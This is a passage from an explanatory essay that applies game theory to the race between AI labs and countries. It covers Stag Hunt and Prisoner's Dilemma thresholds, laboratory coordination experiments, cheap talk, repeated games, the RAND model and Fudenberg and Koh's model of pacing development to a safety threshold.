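Suppose each lab estimates p for itself, the estimates never differ by more than one percentage point, and each lab thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it. A lab whose estimate is under 10% believes it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it races whatever it expects of its rival. A lab whose estimate is 10.1% faces a nearly even chance that its rival's estimate is under 10% and that the rival will therefore certainly race. It can be little more than half sure that its rival will show restraint, but its trust threshold at 10.1% is about 99%, so it races too.

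The next lab up, at 10.2%, can work this out. It knows that any rival with a lower estimate will race, so it is also at best about half sure that its rival will hold back, and it races. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate until the confidence a lab needs to hold back falls to one half, at 18%. A similar argument runs downwards from the other end. If there is some level of risk at which restraint is better even against a racer, as in the Harmony cases of the previous section, then a lab just below that level is at least half sure that its rival will hold back. It needs much less confidence than that, so it holds back. The two arguments meet at 18%, so the only remaining outcome is that labs race below that figure and hold back above it.

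Even a little doubt can undermine restraint. A lab that estimates the risk at 14% is sure that the game is a Stag Hunt, and sure that its rival knows this too, because the rival's estimate is at least 13%. But a rival at 13% can't rule out that the first lab is at 12%, and a lab at 12% would have to allow for a rival at 11%. Four such steps lead down to 10%, where racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. More accurate private estimates make the steps smaller and more numerous, but they still lead to 10%. An estimate that both labs can see, and know the other can see, might prevent this. That suggests one published risk assessment would do more for restraint than two confidential ones that happen to agree.

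Real people may not reason through so many steps, and they probably wouldn't switch suddenly from racing to restraint at exactly 18%. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how well risk dominance predicts what people choose.

### Stag Hunts in the laboratory

In one of these experiments, published in 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck had 192 people play Stag Hunts for 75 rounds, in groups of eight with changing partners. Each group played one of three games, all with a trust threshold of 80%. The middle game is the same as the AI race in the running example at a risk of p = 0.122, except for the scale of the payoffs. Its results are among those that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled from eight experiments with 970 participants. In the first round 70% of the players cooperated, and in the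 eighth 55% did. Cooperation varied widely between groups by then, at 13% in one group and 88% in another.

Another of the three games had the same threshold, but a player who cooperated alone lost eight times what the pair stood to gain from cooperating, instead of 0.8 times. Cooperation in that game fell from 53% to 31%, so people respond to more than the threshold. Battalio and colleagues attributed the difference to the stronger incentive to choose the better reply. A later test, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that this incentive made no difference when the range of one action's payoffs relative to the other's was held constant. People's choices changed with that relative range instead.

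Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students played 16 different Stag Hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every time. Here are five of the games, each with the risk of catastrophe that would give AI labs the same threshold.

| Trust threshold | Equivalent risk (p) | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 10.9% | 40% | 9% |
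| 80% | 12.2% | 60% | 50% |
| 47% | 19.1% | 59% | 40% |
| 44% | 20.0% | 73% | 84% |
| 24% | 32.1% | 84% | 97% |

People cooperate more when they need less trust, and this difference grows with experience. But risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Most of the students had stopped cooperating by the end at a threshold of 47%, where cooperation is risk-dominant, while half still cooperated at 80%, where it isn't. Cooperation also depends on the setting. In a game with a threshold of 62%, only 20% of the students cooperated in the last round when it was one of 16 games they played. When other students played only that game, cooperation rose with experience to a high level. The researchers tried to explain this difference by the complexity of the task, but couldn't. For AI labs, then, 18% is better read as the middle of a range over which restraint becomes more likely,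 rather than the point at which it begins.

Larger groups do much worse, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 14 to 16 students in a group and had each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student got $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got $0.10.

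Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort, 1. They understood the game, since 96% were choosing the highest effort, 7, by the fifth round when the experimenters made effort free. When effort cost money again, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students then played in pairs with the same payoffs. In pairs that stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while effort in pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend.

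The arithmetic in the previous section explains much of this. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, both kinds of mistake cost 60 cents, so the trust threshold is 50%. That is enough in a pair, but in a group of 16, a student has to be more than 95% sure of each of the other 15. Crawford makes the same point about stability. In a large group, one person who drops to the lowest effort makes everyone else wish they had done so too.

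Blume and Ortmann (2007) saw this happen with groups of nine in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*. About 80% of the players chose 7 in the first round, but in three of the four groups one person chose 1, and the others followed. There are more than two frontier labs but far fewer than 16, so neither the fixed pairs nor the large groups are a close match. The fixed pairs also differed from the others because each player's choice could influence what the same partner did next.

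Blume and Ortmann also ran a game closer to a quorum, in which pay depended on the median effort of the nine players, so one person could not drag the group down. Even so, only two of eight groups ended with a majority choosing 7. In similar experiments that Crawford describes, groups stayed at whatever median they started with. A median rule seems to stop one person from improving a mediocre arrangement as well as from ruining a good one, although the two games also differed in how heavily they penalised a wrong choice. If this carries over to labs, a standard that most of them meet from the beginning would be hard to tighten later.

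### Whether promises help

Blume and Ortmann's was the only one of those games in which the players could talk to each other first. The obvious way for labs to remedy a lack of trust is to say that they will hold back. Economists call such a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promising to cooperate should not work in many Stag Hunts. In his example R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who intends to play safe gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not, so this player has a reason to promise cooperation. A player who means to cooperate makes the same promise, so the promise carries no information. AI labs have an even stronger incentive to make false promises. At p = 0.12, a lab that means to race gets −2 if its rival believes its promise and holds back, and −10.8 if the rival races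 too. Skyrms's hunters have no such incentive, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi, who by 1995 had given up payoff dominance and relied on risk dominance alone, as Charness (2000) recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. The economist Joseph Farrell thought the argument compelling if players choose their move before their message, but not if they speak first. He and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway. In a Stag Hunt, a player who expects others to believe a promise of restraint does best to keep it. Aumann showed only that a liar would also like to be believed, and whether that makes a promise unconvincing depends on how many liars the listener expects.

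Talking before play raised cooperation much more in one Stag Hunt than in another. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 people at the University of Manchester play one of two versions, with or without first announcing their intentions to each other. In one game the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did, so Aumann's objection did not apply. Talk raised the share of pairs that cooperated from 2% to 70%. In the other, a player who meant to play safe gained if the partner cooperated, so the objection did apply, and talk raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5%. People who announced that they would cooperate did so 87% of the time in the first game and 45% in the second. The second game also had a higher trust threshold, 87.5% against 80%, but without talk people played the two games almost identically, so the threshold is unlikely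 to be the main reason for the difference.

Charness had students in Barcelona play games to which Aumann's objection applies, and let only one player in each pair send a message. Both players cooperated in 86% of cases, compared with 16% when neither could send a message. The result hardly changed as the trust threshold rose from 67% to 88%. Even with the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' second game, 84% of pairs cooperated. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or that a written note is more believable than a message on a screen, but reaches no firm conclusion.

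When Charness had senders choose an action before writing their message, and receivers knew this, only 38% of pairs cooperated, though some groups cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. Farrell had distinguished between messages sent before and after the sender's choice, and the same distinction applies to promises between AI labs. A lab that promises restraint when its next training run is already under way has already made its decision, so its rivals should find that promise harder to believe than one about a run it has not yet planned.

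Promises were very weak evidence of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 79% of senders promised to cooperate and 12% of those did. So before a lab can judge a rival's promise, it has to judge which game the rival thinks they are playing. If the rival puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, its promise should count for little, however sincerely its staff talk about danger.

Talk can also help larger groups. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, set up a four-player Stag Hunt between language models, all of them now well behind the frontier. In groups of four different models, letting each send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model family cooperated about half the time with or without the message. In a different game, contributing to a common pot benefited the group but left the contributor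 worse off. Talk raised contributions in that game from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184 tokens to 128, because agents that announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Blume and Ortmann's groups of nine are a harder test, because in one of their games a single player could spoil the result for everyone. Before each round, every player could announce an effort, and all nine saw how many had announced each number. None of the four groups without messages ended with a majority choosing the highest effort, but six of the eight groups with messages did. In the first round, 86% of those who announced the highest effort went on to choose it. In the other two groups with messages, many players kept announcing the highest effort while choosing a lower one. One of these groups fell to the lowest effort, and the other settled in the middle.

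## What changes when the choice is made again and again

Two labs that will face the same choice again at the next training run can each respond if the other races. This can make restraint an equilibrium even if a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a single round is already a Stag Hunt, restraint requires less trust when the game is repeated.

### Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both labs race if they play only once. To add up payoffs over many rounds, economists multiply the next round's payoff by a continuation weight, δ, which is a player's patience times the chance that there is a next round. They multiply the following round's payoff by δ², and so on, so a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1/(1 − δ).

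A lab using the strategy called grim trigger holds back until its rival races, and then races in every later round. Two labs that both use it get 3 in every round. A lab that breaks the arrangement gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that. Keeping to it pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat is credible, because a lab whose rival is going to race for ever can do no better than race too.

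At δ = 0.75, a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 4. If each lab chooses at the start between grim trigger and always racing, the totals are:

| δ = 0.75 | Lab B: grim trigger | Lab B: always racing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: grim trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Lab A: always racing | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each round is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice between grim trigger and always racing is a Stag Hunt with R = 12, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 3. Trusting a rival that always races lowers a lab's total payoff by only 1, because the rival can surprise it only once. Distrusting a rival that uses grim trigger lowers it by 4. A lab should therefore use grim trigger if it is at least 20% sure that its rival is using it too.

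At δ = 0.5 it would have to be certain. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter threshold than the usual one, above which grim trigger is risk-dominant against always racing:

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the payoffs above, this is 0.6. The lower threshold leaves out S because a lab that is sure of its rival never expects to receive it. A lab with doubts has to allow for S, so this formula includes it.

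The folk theorem, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* proves, implies that patience also makes many other outcomes possible. Sufficiently patient players can reach almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets more than the others could hold it down to. Always racing remains an equilibrium however patient the labs are, and some very unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. For example, if Lab A holds back in every round and Lab B only in every other round, they average about 1.5 and 4. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because A would get only 1 per round if the arrangement collapsed. Repetition can therefore make fair restraint possible, but labs still have to settle on it among many alternatives.

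### What people do when the game repeats

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette tested both thresholds with 266 students at New York University. After each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a computer decided at random whether the pair would play another round, with a probability of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. When a game ended, the students started a new one with new partners, and each played between 23 and 77 games. Dal Bó and Fréchette also varied R, which moved the two thresholds. The figures below are for cooperation in the first round of a game.

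| Status of cooperation | Games starting in a session's first 10 rounds | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 5.5% |
| An equilibrium, but not risk-dominant | 31% | 22% |
| An equilibrium and risk-dominant | 46.5% | 70.6% |

Even where cooperation was risk-dominant, it fell between the first game and the last in three of the nine sessions. Cooperation reached a high level in every session only when the games were longer and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, was at its highest. Under those conditions, a student needed to be only 16% sure that their partner would cooperate to do better by cooperating too.

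*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) later pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, 56% of players started by cooperating when cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 16% when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. For labs with the payoffs above, 0.6 is therefore the more useful threshold, although passing it does not guarantee cooperation. In two of the pooled experiments, cooperation was risk-dominant and δ was 0.875, but 86% cooperated in one and only about a third in the other. The loss from cooperating alone, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, was more than ten times as large in the second experiment.

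Participants learned most of this behaviour through practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Frontier labs are playing their first, and although their staff can work out in advance when cooperation is worthwhile, which the students in these experiments mostly didn't, each lab also needs to know that its rivals have worked it out and will act on it.

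### Repeating a Stag Hunt

Repetition also helps labs that are already in a Stag Hunt. If each lab chooses between grim trigger and always racing, the trust threshold is

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S) + (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)).

The last term, which is new, is what a lab loses in later rounds if its racing sets off permanent mutual racing. The formula holds for both kinds of game. The table compares the Prisoner's Dilemma above with the running example at a 12% risk of catastrophe, treating that race's payoffs as the payoffs of one round.

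| Continuation weight (δ) | Trust needed, Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust needed, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one round) | no amount is enough | 81% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 8% |

The games differ most when the future counts for little. By δ = 0.75, repetition matters so much that it hardly makes a difference which game the labs play in each round.

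Small early rounds can build trust at low risk. Suppose a lab in the Stag Hunt faces one large round, and its rival either plays grim trigger or always races. Without a trial, the lab must be at least 81% sure that its rival plays grim trigger before it should hold back. Now add a trial round first, with a tenth of the stakes. If the lab holds back in the trial and the rival races, the lab loses 0.88. If the lab races against a grim-trigger rival, it loses 0.2 at once and another 10.8 in the large round, when the rival races in return. The lab should therefore hold back in the trial even if it is only 7% sure that its rival plays grim trigger. A six-week delay in training could serve as such a trial.

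If the large round is a Stag Hunt, a rival would gain nothing by behaving well in the trial in order to cheat later. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it could gain from this, so good behaviour in the trial is much weaker evidence that it will cooperate in the large round.

Precedents seem fragile when the payoffs change. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, had groups of ten play a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, changing only T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Each game had a 5/6 chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated more in the Stag Hunt whichever game came first, and no group that had learned to cooperate fully in the Stag Hunt continued to do so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma carried over to the Stag Hunt in some groups, but not in most. The players met a random member of their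 group in each round, so they couldn't build trust in a particular partner. Labs know who their rivals are, which could make both good and bad precedents last longer.

A bad start can do lasting damage when the payoffs stay the same. Under grim trigger, one early breach leads to racing in every later round, even if the breach was accidental or the other lab misread what happened. Askell and colleagues describe trust as prone to vicious and virtuous cycles, and suggest that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from starting a vicious one. Most people seem to be more forgiving than grim trigger. In the 2011 experiment, the cooperative strategy that Dal Bó and Fréchette identified most often among experienced students was tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

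### When everyone knows which round is the last

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, both labs race in every round. They race in the last round whatever happened before, because there is no later round in which they could be punished for it. Restraint in the next-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so both labs race then too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this happens whenever the one-round game has a single equilibrium, however much is at stake in the future.

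In a Stag Hunt, restraint can last even when the labs know which round is the last. If each lab expects the other to hold back in that round, both do best by holding back, so restraint in every round is an equilibrium even without a threat. The labs can also use the last round as a reward, by holding back in it only if nobody has raced before. Benoit and Krishna proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that under weak conditions a long game with a fixed end allows nearly all the outcomes that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. A Stag Hunt meets the important condition, which is that each player does better in one equilibrium of the single round than in another.

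People don't reason backwards as thoroughly as the theory requires. In Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known end, many players cooperate at first and stop near the end. Even so, Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games that were as long on average.

The last round of the AI race could also have different payoffs from the rest. Suppose the earlier rounds are Stag Hunts, but by the last one safety research has cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%. In the running example, that makes the last round a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both labs race in it. Because they will race then whatever happened earlier, the last round adds the same amount to every outcome of the round before, so that earlier round is still a Stag Hunt. The labs can hold back until the last round and then race at a lower risk than at the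 start.

A single Stag Hunt at the end can support restraint in a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas before it. Suppose the final round has R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the earlier rounds have T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A lab that races in the next-to-last round gains 2, but loses 3 if its rival responds by racing in the final round. That loss is enough to deter patient labs from racing early. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat every repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can last if the end-game has several equilibria whose payoffs differ enough to serve as a threat, and this matters more than whether the game is finite or infinite.

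This analysis assumes that one round's choices don't change the payoffs of the next, but in AI they probably do. A lab that enters the final sprint with a lead is more likely to win it, so a lab that sees the sprint coming has a reason to start early. The Prisoner's Dilemma at the end can therefore turn earlier rounds into Prisoner's Dilemmas when they would otherwise be Stag Hunts.

### What could end the race

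More likely, nobody will know in advance which round is the last. One lab might gain a decisive lead, a catastrophe might leave nothing to compete for, or a lab might run out of money and leave. Suppose the chance of such an ending is 40% per round and the labs' patience is 0.95. Then δ = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint is an equilibrium, but it is risky because it only makes sense for a lab that is at least 61% sure the other is using grim trigger. Restraint is risk-dominant if the chance of an ending is below 37%, and it stops being an equilibrium if that chance is above 47%.

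These percentages depend on how long a round is. If the chance of an ending within a year is 40%, and the labs can respond to each other every three months, δ is 0.87 per round and the trust they need falls to 8%. But a lab close to bankruptcy has a lower δ than its rivals, and restraint has to be worthwhile for every lab.

Expectations about later rounds also matter. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, the continuation weight starts close to 1 and falls gradually towards one half, but there is never a last round. With T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.6. Everyone can see that the weight will eventually fall below 0.6 and stay there, so nobody cooperates even at the start. If T is 4, the required weight is only 0.5, and cooperation can last. Labs that expect AI progress to make each round more likely to be decisive may be in a similar position, and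 their restraint could fail years before the decisive rounds arrive.

The trust the labs need also depends on how the race ends. If racing brings a catastrophe closer, it shortens the time a lab has to enjoy its gains. Suppose δ is 0.57 while both labs hold back but 0.4 once either has raced, and both get nothing once the game ends. The trust they need then falls from 61% to 43%. A decisive victory instead raises the trust needed, because the losing lab can't punish a lab that has won by racing.

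### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues argue that the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of the race, which is that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. They built their RAND model around this feature. In it, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Restraint here means keeping to the baseline, which is much less than a pause.

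In the one-round version, exactly one country develops AGI. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance is x, which is less than one half. When either country races, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the payoffs are:

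| | Formula | c = 30 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| T | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 54 | 64 |
| P | (A + B)/2 − c | 30 | 40 |
| S | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 6 | 16 |
| Game | | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Before subtracting the cost c, a country gains G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing, which is 24 in this example. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if G is greater than c and a Stag Hunt if c is greater than G. The trust threshold in the Stag Hunt is G/c, so at c = 30 a country must be 80% sure that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is risk-dominant only when c is more than twice G.

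The model leaves out the possibility that two racers are more dangerous than one. If the harm were 20 with one racer and 50 with two, mutual racing would be worth only 10, less than the 16 a country gets by holding back while its rival races, and the game would be Chicken. Abraham and colleagues call Chicken unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion depends on the harm being the same with one racer or two. They list greater harm with two racers as a possible extension of their work.

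In the repeated game, each round has the same probability of ending without AGI. The countries don't discount the future, so this probability serves as the discount factor, δ. Until AGI arrives, they earn returns each round from ordinary progress in AI. Each country gets C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the restrained country gets E.

Suppose first that each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

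G − c < (C − F)δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8, AGI takes five rounds to arrive on average, and four of them bring interim returns. With c = 20, restraint requires C to exceed F by more than 1, so a country must earn more per round when both hold back than when it races alone. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This is true only if C is greater than F; if F is greater, a long wait makes restraint harder. With c = 30, the one-round game is a Stag Hunt, but racing becomes the better reply to restraint if F exceeds C by 1.5 at δ = 0.8, or by about 0.3 at δ = 0.95. This is a serious problem for companies because they sell what they build along the way.

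Grim trigger makes restraint much easier. If any breach leads both countries to race until AGI arrives, restraint lasts when

c + (C − D)δ/(1 − δ) > (1 − δ)G + δ(F − D).

The left side contains the cost that restraint avoids and the extra interim returns from holding back together. The right side contains the gains from one round of racing alone, which are a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in that round and higher interim returns if it doesn't. With c = 20, δ = 0.8, C = 2, D = 1 and F = 4, the left side is 24 and the right side is 7.2, so restraint is an equilibrium. With the same values, both countries would race if they had to fix their pace in advance. With no interim returns, a cost of 4.8 is enough to support restraint, compared with 24 in the one-round game.

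This result is probably too optimistic. In the model, a country that has raced alone goes back to an even chance as soon as its rival starts racing. A real head start in chips, data or research would not disappear so quickly. If it lasted until AGI arrived, a single breach would be worth nearly the full G, and the cost needed to deter it would be close to 24 again. In the model, racing also doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. If it did, the rival would have less time to catch up.

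Abraham and colleagues use a model that allows for both games, and they don't estimate A, B, c or x. The "Prisoner's Dilemma" in their title is a judgement about what decision-makers currently believe. If the United States and China both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they argue, the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As signs of this attitude, they cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 and Google co-founder Sergey Brin's call for 60-hour weeks to win the race. They expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the dangers. The title could become out of date if new evidence changed decision-makers' estimate of c.

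### What makes restraint easier to keep

The five factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation also apply when the choice repeats. Four of them concern payoffs. The table shows how the two thresholds change when one of the starting payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 changes by half a point.

| Factor | Change | Equilibrium from δ = | Risk-dominant above δ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.50 | 0.60 |
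| Shared upside | R rises to 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Low exposure | S rises to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Low advantage | T falls to 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Shared downside | P falls to 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Raising R, the payoff from mutual restraint, helps most. Raising S, the payoff to a lab that holds back alone, does not help make restraint an equilibrium, but it lowers the amount of trust that restraint requires. Making mutual racing worse is as effective as raising R in making restraint risk-dominant, but it leaves the labs worse off if restraint fails.

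Askell and colleagues give examples of how to change these payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S, while legal liability for harm lowers T and P. Some measures work better with government backing. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions. Unlike grim trigger, a regulator's sanctions can also punish the lab at fault without starting a race.

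The remaining factor is trust. Askell and colleagues explain that, over several rounds, trust involves both the probability that the rival will hold back if the lab does and the probability that it will race if the lab races. If the rival always holds back, the first probability is high, but a selfish lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma has no reason to hold back too.

Threats of retaliation are weakest near the end of the race, when there may be no later round in which to carry them out. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A rival that believed this would have less to fear from being slightly behind and less reason to cut corners in the final rounds. But OpenAI would have to keep the promise when breaking it was most tempting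 and its rivals had the least time to respond.

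## Pacing development to a moving safety threshold

The repeated games above divide the race into rounds with fixed payoffs. A real lab can change its speed at any time, and the danger grows as its models advance faster than the means of controlling them. Fudenberg and Koh model both features, with two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances in the background. They ask when firms that care only about profit will slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

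### Capability, safety and hazard

At every moment each firm picks a speed between zero and one, and its capability, A, grows at that speed. Development costs nothing. A firm that pauses keeps what it has built and can resume at any time.

The safety threshold represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one, which the firms can't change. The danger depends on D, the leading firm's capability minus the safety threshold. While D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above zero, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster arrives. For example, a constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may jump when D passes zero and may keep rising after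 that, though not at an increasing rate. If development pauses above the threshold, existing models remain risky until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r, which must exceed α − β because otherwise racing forever without a disaster would have infinite value.

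Two firms that are level at the threshold can pace, which means that both advance at speed g. They then face no risk, and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race instead, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

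With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400, and racing at a hazard of 0.9 is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345.

When the hazard rises with D, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. It is a weighted average of the hazards the firms face as they race, with more weight on the early ones. A hazard of 6.41 × D, for instance, starts at zero and passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time. Its effective hazard in this example is 0.9.

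### What the two strategies prescribe

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on where the two firms stand:

| Position | What the pacing strategy prescribes |
|---|---|
| Level, below the threshold | Race up to it |
| Level, at the threshold | Advance at speed g |
| Level, a little above it | Pause until safety catches up, then advance at speed g |
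| Level, far above it | Race |
| Behind the rival | Race until level |
| Ahead of the rival | Let the rival catch up, if that pays better than keeping the lead |

A firm that is behind can race without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. A leader at the threshold advances at speed g until its rival catches up, and then both advance at that speed. A leader above the threshold pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. In both cases, the leader gives up its lead in return for a safer future.

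That exchange is worthwhile only if the lead is small. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold lets its rival catch up if the leader earns no more than about 2.4 times as much as the rival. With a larger lead, it races forever. At a hazard of 0.6, it races even if it earns just 14% more. If the hazard rises gradually with D, a leader above the threshold may race for a while before it pauses. Its lead stays the same while both firms race, so delaying the pause prolongs the lead while the extra danger is still small.

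Labs that are level but above the threshold face a similar choice. At a hazard of 0.9, they pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a wait with an 11% chance of disaster. If safety is further behind, the lost growth and continued exposure outweigh the benefit of waiting, so they race. Two labs that both follow the pacing strategy can therefore still race forever if they start too late.

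### Why there are two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy from any starting position. Their Theorem 1 compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
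|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs, inclusive | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

"Only" here means "only one of these two strategies", since the theorem doesn't rule out every other equilibrium. It does show that below the lower cutoff, firms that start tied at the threshold don't pace forever in any Markov perfect equilibrium.

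The lower cutoff comes from comparing mutual pacing with mutual racing. A firm at the threshold can secure at least the value of mutual racing by racing, since its rival can't go any faster. If mutual pacing is worth less than that, either firm will abandon it. Pacing reduces the growth of the firms' profits from α − β to g(α − β), a loss of (1 − g)(α − β), so it is worthwhile when it removes a hazard at least that large.

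The upper cutoff comes from the case where a leader's rival never slows down. A leader at the threshold can remove all the danger for a while by advancing at speed g. Its own progress then adds (1 − g)α less to its profit growth, and the rival does not offset this loss by slowing down too. Below the upper cutoff, the loss outweighs the hazard avoided, so racing is the best reply to racing. Above it, the leader gains by pacing, at least until its rival draws level, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

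In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, its rival is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, it gets only 0.3396, but if the rival also paces once it is level, the leader gets 0.370. The leader therefore does better to pace if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace too.

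The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, where β is how much each firm's progress hurts the other. A higher β lowers the lower cutoff and leaves the upper one unchanged. Fiercer competition therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because it makes a mutual race less profitable. This result holds because the firms see and answer each other's moves immediately. In a one-round game, fiercer competition would mainly add to the temptation to race.

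### The Stag Hunt between the cutoffs

The region between the cutoffs is essentially a Stag Hunt, though Fudenberg and Koh don't use the name. Racing and pacing are both equilibria there, and both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

It is a Stag Hunt only because the firms can respond to each other. Suppose that each had to choose between speed g and full speed at the start, from a tie at the threshold, and could never change its mind. The model's profit formula then gives these payoffs:

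| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed | Equilibria if firms respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both |
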